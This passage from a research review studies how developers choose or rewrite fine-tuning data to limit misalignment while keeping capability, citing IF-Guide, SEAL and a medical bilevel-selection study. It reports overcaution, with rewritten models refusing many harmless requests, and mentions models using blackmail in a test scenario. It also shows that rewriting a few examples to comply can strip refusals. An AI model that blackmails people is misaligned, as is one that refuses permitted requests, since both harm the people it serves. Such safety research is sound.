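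On OLMo 2 1B, Luo and colleagues also tested other ways to choose the examples. TRAK, the gradient methods without a curvature correction, and ranking by loss mostly did little better than random selection when the aim was more abstention. Ranking by the size of the influence score, regardless of sign, worked well. This makes sense for rewriting, because the new response can change the direction of an example's effect. When the team recomputed the influence scores with the rewritten responses, the scores of examples that had discouraged abstention changed sign.

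Selecting examples with a probe for unanswerable questions worked well for making the model abstain less, but poorly for making it abstain more. Many of the highest-ranked examples probably contained abstentions already, so rewriting them as abstentions changed little.

The team repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. Before any change, the model scored 84.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where a higher score means safer behaviour.

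| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Random examples | Top of the influence ranking | Bottom of the influence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 80.6% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Rewrite to refuse | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.8% |
| Rewrite to comply | 63.1% | 41.6% | 58.4% |

Rewriting examples could lower the model's safety score far more than raise it, partly because the model was already fairly safe. On a set of adversarial harmful prompts, rewriting the top group to refuse raised the score from 79.2% to 88.0%, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Its score on XSTest, which measures this problem, fell from 51.6% to 25.2%. The choice of examples did not always matter much. Rewriting random examples to comply lowered the safety score to 34.6%, compared with 33.4% for the top group.

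Luo and colleagues consider rewriting most natural for behaviours with a clear opposite, such as answering and abstaining, but many misaligned behaviours have no clear opposite. Even when the opposite seems obvious, a narrow edit may not be enough. Rosser and Lee also replaced responses with edited versions, but they removed only the bold markers, and the text presumably still read like a typical assistant's.

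Replacing whole responses with another model's makes a bigger change, but the learner may also pick up that model's other traits and limitations. OLMo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail in Google DeepMind's scenario, so it may have avoided blackmail only because it was not capable enough. Gemini 3 Flash noticed the opportunity slightly less often after training on OLMo responses. But when it did notice, it was less likely to use blackmail than after training on any other model's responses, so lower ability probably does not fully explain why it used blackmail less.

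## Separating misaligned lessons from capability gains

Most of the safety filters described so far predict only harm. Rejecting all the data would minimize harm, but the model would learn nothing. Developers fine-tune a model to improve its capabilities, so they also need to predict what each example would add to them.

### The two-part rule

Let $C$ be the model's loss on the tasks the developer cares about, so that a fall in $C$ is a gain in capability, and let $M$ be a measure of misalignment. For an example with gradient $g$, one-step lookahead forecasts both changes:

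$$\Delta C \approx -\eta\,\langle\nabla C,\,g\rangle, \qquad \Delta M \approx -\eta\,\langle\nabla M,\,g\rangle$$

The *two-part rule* admits data that lowers $C$, as long as $M$ rises by no more than a set limit. Any other forecasting method could supply the two numbers.

Suppose the learner has only two parameters, the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, the gradient of $C$ is $(1, 0)$, and the gradient of $M$ is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The three examples below are equally useful but affect $M$ differently.

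| Example | Gradient | Change in $C$ | Change in $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | −0.1 | +0.06 |
| Q | (1, 1) | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| R | (1, −1) | −0.1 | +0.14 |

A zero-tolerance filter, which rejects every example that raises $M$, keeps only Q. But three copies of Q lower $M$ by 0.06, exactly as much as one copy of P raises it. If the effects add up, these four examples leave $M$ unchanged and lower $C$ by 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the three copies of Q alone. A limit on the whole batch therefore admits more capability than the same limit on each example. The developer looks for the set $S$ that solves

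$$\min_S\;\sum_{i\in S}\Delta C_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S}\Delta M_i \le m$$

where $m$ is the limit. A simple procedure is to take every example that lowers both measures, then add others in order of capability gained per unit of $M$ until the total reaches the limit. With ten copies of each example and a limit of zero, it takes all ten copies of Q and three of P, and $C$ falls by 1.3 instead of 1.0. This helps only when data like Q is scarce. A developer with plenty of it could just train on more of it.

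The batch limit is riskier than zero tolerance because it admits harmful examples and relies on others to offset them. The offset may be smaller than predicted, since similar examples often have diminishing effects. If the three copies of Q lowered $M$ by only 0.02 in total, the batch of four would raise it by 0.04. If $M$ combines several behaviours, a fall in flattery could also offset a rise in deception, so each serious behaviour needs its own limit. The limit should apply to the running total, because a limit of 0.001 per batch would permit a rise of 1 over a thousand batches.

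None of the studies below applies this rule in full. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) take the most similar approach in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, where they judge the selected data as a distribution instead of scoring each example by itself. The others are still useful because they measure both safety and capability after retraining.

### Penalising harmful tokens

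Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried to make language models less toxic by changing how they learn from web text. They first tested ordinary influence functions. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens, removed the documents with the most influence on toxic completions, and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but worsened perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 21%.

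Their method, IF-Guide, differs from this in three ways:

1. It subtracts the average gradient for non-toxic completions from the average for toxic ones, so that common words and punctuation no longer get high scores.
2. It scores every token separately, because a toxic document consists mostly of harmless words. It then selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the text, starting with the documents where such tokens are densest.
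3. It trains the model to make the selected tokens less likely instead of deleting them.

If $T$ is the set of selected positions in a document, the new loss is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

With $\lambda=0$ the model ignores the selected tokens, and with $\lambda=1$ it pushes their probability down as hard as it pushes the others up.

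The team tested for toxicity by giving each model up to 10,000 prompts, generating 25 short completions per prompt, and counting the prompts for which the Detoxify classifier rated at least one completion toxic. They measured capability by perplexity on web text and by performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The table shows the results for Pythia-410M.

| Treatment of the training text | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
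|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.8 | 47.6% |
| Replace documents that Detoxify flags | 33.4% | 20.6 | 46.4% |
| Ignore IF-Guide's tokens | 26.3% | 20.8 | 48.2% |
| Penalise IF-Guide's tokens | 8.5% | 21.9 | 46.2% |
| Penalise tokens with the highest ordinary influence | 43.4% | 21.0 | 48.1% |
| Penalise text that Detoxify flags | 21.1% | 88.4 | 16.9% |

When both methods only remove text from training, forecasting effects beats the content filter by about seven points. Penalising the tokens adds another 18 points, but it matters which tokens are penalised. In the last row, the penalty also fell on ordinary words and ruined the model, because Detoxify flags whole passages.

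The comparisons did not include methods that ignore or penalise random tokens. The method in the fifth row is a partial substitute, because it applies the same penalty to less well-chosen tokens and works much less well.

Larger models lost more capability. Llama 3.2 1B's perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0, and its LAMBADA accuracy fell from 50.7% to 44.5%. Coalson and colleagues attribute the loss to the small training set. Applying the penalty during later fine-tuning reduced toxicity by a similar factor and raised perplexity by at most 6.5%, so developers would probably do better to apply it at that stage.

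Token scores also transferred well between models. Scores from Pythia-160M worked for models several times larger, although any two models agreed on only 40% to 52% of the selected tokens, so many different selections can evidently be effective. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) applies token-level selection to fine-tuning, on the grounds that accepting or rejecting whole examples gives a poor balance between safety and usefulness.

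### Choosing fine-tuning data with a safe reference set

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to protect a model's safety during fine-tuning. It learns a weight for each fine-tuning example by solving the bilevel problem introduced earlier, with safe answers as the validation data.

SEAL trains two copies of the model, one on the safe data and the weighted examples together, and the other on the weighted examples alone. If the first copy predicts an example worse than the second does, fitting the safe data has made that example harder to fit, and SEAL lowers its weight. This comparison makes SEAL less likely to penalise examples that are merely difficult. A second copy takes a lot of memory, so SEAL also has a version that uses only the loss. Both versions end by dropping the lowest-ranked examples and training on the rest with equal weights.

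The tests used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, from the instruction set Orca, and from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. SEAL's win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answers were better, was higher than that of random selection, a control, by 8.5% for Llama 3 8B and 9.7% for Merlinite 7B. A win rate measures the general quality of answers, so these results are weak evidence about particular skills such as mathematics.

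SEAL also covers only half of the two-part rule. It uses the safe data to set the examples' weights, and its objective gives no extra weight to an example for teaching a useful skill. The learner gains capability only from whatever useful examples remain after selection.

Xiao and colleagues tested their version on a mixture of ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges. They measured safety by Llama 3 8B's loss on held-out safe answers, which was 0.92 after random selection and 0.85 after bilevel selection. Bilevel selection also trains on safe answers, so the fairer comparison is with training on the safe answers and the whole mixture together, which gave 0.88. Bilevel selection also improved the overall results on five question-answering benchmarks, which they used to measure capability. But they did not check whether the model answered harmful requests, and a model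 that predicts safe answers slightly better may still comply with many of them.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of this kind. It uses 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 28% of the doctors' replies as reasonably safe. One reply told a patient with a swollen neck after dental surgery that they didn't need to postpone a trip that included flying and diving.

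The team had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 replies. Clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these, which became the safe reference set. The team mixed the other 20,000 with 5,000 high-risk originals, and each method selected 20,000 examples from this pool. The team's method adds a term to SEAL's objective that spreads the weights more evenly. In an earlier test, SEAL had given 42% of the total weight to 5% of the examples, which left the rest of the ranking unreliable.

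They measured capability with HealthBench, which grades answers to medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. They measured safety as the share of safe answers to 466 patient questions. Each cell in the table shows the HealthBench score, followed by the share of safe answers.

| Selection from the pool | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 examples | 15.1 / 57.3% | 30.8 / 79.8% |
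| Random | 14.6 / 62.9% | 31.2 / 81.8% |
| DSIR (similar wording to the safe set) | 17.0 / 62.7% | 32.4 / 81.3% |
| LESS (similar gradients to the safe set) | 16.5 / 63.1% | 31.3 / 82.0% |
| SEAL | 18.9 / 64.7% | 31.3 / 82.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | 19.0 / 69.3% | 31.8 / 85.6% |

The new method improves safety without reducing medical ability. But for Llama, random deletion alone achieves almost half of the 12-point gain over using the whole pool. Random deletion leaves the proportion of high-risk replies in the pool about the same, so its gain may come from training for fewer steps or from chance, since the team used one random seed. LESS did no better than random deletion, but without that control it would have seemed to make the model noticeably safer.

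The set-up also favours the filters, because each one removed 5,000 examples, exactly the number of high-risk originals in the pool. A developer would not normally know that number. HealthBench covers only medicine, so the model's other abilities might have changed undetected.

### Comparison with content filters

Content filters work well when the aim is to keep a model from learning specific information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered out biology text that might help someone build a weapon. Their stronger filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.4% of the main training text. A weaker filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could keep them.

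The filtered models did much worse on WMDP-Bio, a proxy test for dangerous biological knowledge, than a model trained on the same number of tokens of unfiltered text. When they had to answer without seeing the options, they scored no better than chance. Their results on general knowledge, common sense and language tests were not noticeably worse. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, whereas other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred. But the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

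This success doesn't carry over directly to misaligned lessons. A filter can look for a fact about a pathogen because a model can learn the fact from a text only if the text contains it. But a misaligned lesson may have no recognisable content, as with the number lists that pass on a preference for owls.

Saving compute is a weaker argument for content filters than it seems. The biology filter took about 2,900 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on 80 H100s, for a corpus of 550 billion tokens. IF-Guide needs 7.5 GPU-hours per billion tokens when Pythia-160M does the scoring, which would come to about 4,100 GPU-hours for the same corpus. With a 1-billion-parameter model and no speed-ups, it took 145 GPU-hours per billion tokens, which would come to nearly 80,000. Coalson and colleagues, who developed IF-Guide, consider it impractical for commercial training sets of trillions of tokens.

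Content filtering had a smaller effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the filter undid about a sixth of the increase.

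Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filter probably came too late to remove what the base model had learned from its original training text. The remaining gain may also come largely from better programming skills, which no filter for hacking material would remove.

### Errors in the measures

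Even a perfectly accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision if it predicts the wrong quantity. In the two-parameter example, suppose the measured gradient of $M$ is $(-0.6, 0.8)$ but the gradient of true misalignment is $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, yet Q, the only example that zero tolerance admits, raises true misalignment by 0.02. The mixture of one P and three Qs, which seemed to leave misalignment unchanged, raises it by 0.14. A developer can allow for this error by requiring a margin of safety, but this also rejects more of the useful data.

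The measured drop in toxicity can depend heavily on the classifier. IF-Guide uses Detoxify both to choose its target completions and to grade the results. IF-Guide cut the share of prompts with a toxic completion in Pythia-1B from 59% to 6.5%, as measured by Detoxify. The drop was from 56% to 23% when the same completions were rated by another classifier, which looks for subtler hostility such as stereotyping. This is still a large improvement, but the model learned less thoroughly to avoid the toxicity that Detoxify misses.

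Clinicians agreed with the medical study's automatic judge on 88.8% of 480 answers. Agreement ranged from 82.5% to 97.5% depending on the model and selection method, with 40 answers in each group. The best method beat SEAL by only three to five points, so differences in the judge's accuracy between methods could account for some of that lead. The judge also counts refusals as safe, which could reward a model for being unhelpful, but that does not seem to have happened here, since most answers gave limited information with suitable warnings.

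Capabilities are easier to test than misalignment, but there are far more of them. Coalson and colleagues removed toxic passages from both of their capability tests so that a fall in toxicity would not look like a loss of fluency. This was sensible, but the tests then could not detect whether the model had become worse at reading hostile text, which would matter a great deal to a moderator who wanted a model to recognise abuse. Ordinary benchmarks also miss excessive caution, such as the refusals of harmless requests that Luo and colleagues' rewriting caused.

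The hardest cases are skills that serve both good and bad ends, such as finding flaws in a program, which a user may want to repair or exploit. If a developer counts this skill towards both $C$ and $M$, the two gradients partly conflict, and the angle between them limits how far any selection of data can lower $C$ without raising $M$. In the two-parameter example, a step of length 0.1 in the best direction for capability lowers $C$ by 0.1 and raises $M$ by 0.06. The best step of the same length that leaves $M$ unchanged lowers $C$ by 0.08, a fifth less. If the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, every gain in capability would raise $M$ proportionally.

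It may therefore help to distinguish a dangerous ability from a tendency to misuse it. Moonshot and the biology team wanted their models to be less able to help with attacks, whatever the user's motives. A developer concerned about misalignment may want a model that has a good knowledge of attacks but doesn't carry them out on its own initiative. The second aim conflicts less with capability, but a test has to measure what the model tends to do, which is harder to measure than its knowledge.

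### Dropping, down-weighting and rewriting

Dropping an example is the simplest response to a bad forecast, but it gives up everything the model would have learned from that example. Down-weighting keeps part of it. In the two-parameter example, giving P a third of its normal weight for each copy of Q leaves $M$ unchanged and keeps a third of P's benefit.

Over a large dataset, allowing intermediate weights adds little if the examples' effects are additive and there is only one limit on $M$. The best solution then gives every example a weight of zero or one, with at most one exception. Intermediate weights are more useful when the forecasts are uncertain or the effects level off. They also let a developer adjust the weights gradually, as Driss and colleagues did with reward models.

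A weight can also be negative. IF-Guide's penalty amounts to a weight of −1 on the selected tokens. With a weight below −1, training became unstable, and the models repeated tokens endlessly and scored above 80% for toxicity. A negative weight also reverses any useful lesson in the example. Applying one to R would lower $M$ by 0.14 but raise $C$ by 0.1.

Penalising text may also leave the model able to produce it. When Coalson and colleagues subtracted a "toxicity direction" from the activations of a model trained with IF-Guide, the model's toxicity rose to the maximum. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to suppress toxic language. Suppression might be easier to undo than a real lack of knowledge, although the model did resist adversarial prompts better than an ordinary one.

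Rewriting an example avoids the choice between safety and capability. If a new response turned R into Q, the learner would gain just as much capability and $M$ would fall slightly. The medical study suggests that this can work. Shi and colleagues compared training on the unscreened forum replies with training for the same number of steps on the reviewed replies and those their filter had selected, most of which GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten. Llama's share of safe answers rose from 38.0% to 74.7%, while its HealthBench score hardly changed, from 19.9 to 19.8. An even mixture of the two kinds of data gave the best HealthBench score, 21.3, but only 55.6% of the model's answers were safe. A developer with a firm limit on unsafe answers would therefore accept slightly less medical ability.

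The rewriting required five clinicians to check every reply in the reference set over three rounds and correct by hand those that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fix. Xiao and colleagues offer a less laborious alternative, in which the learner writes new responses to the questions that bilevel selection ranks lowest. When a tenth of the responses were regenerated this way, the loss on safe answers fell from 0.85 to 0.82. In a separate experiment on answer quality, regenerating a fifth made training unstable. The new responses may also reproduce any misaligned habits the learner already has. If no trustworthy rewriter is available, developers can still keep the data by using preventative steering, but they must know in advance which trait to guard against.
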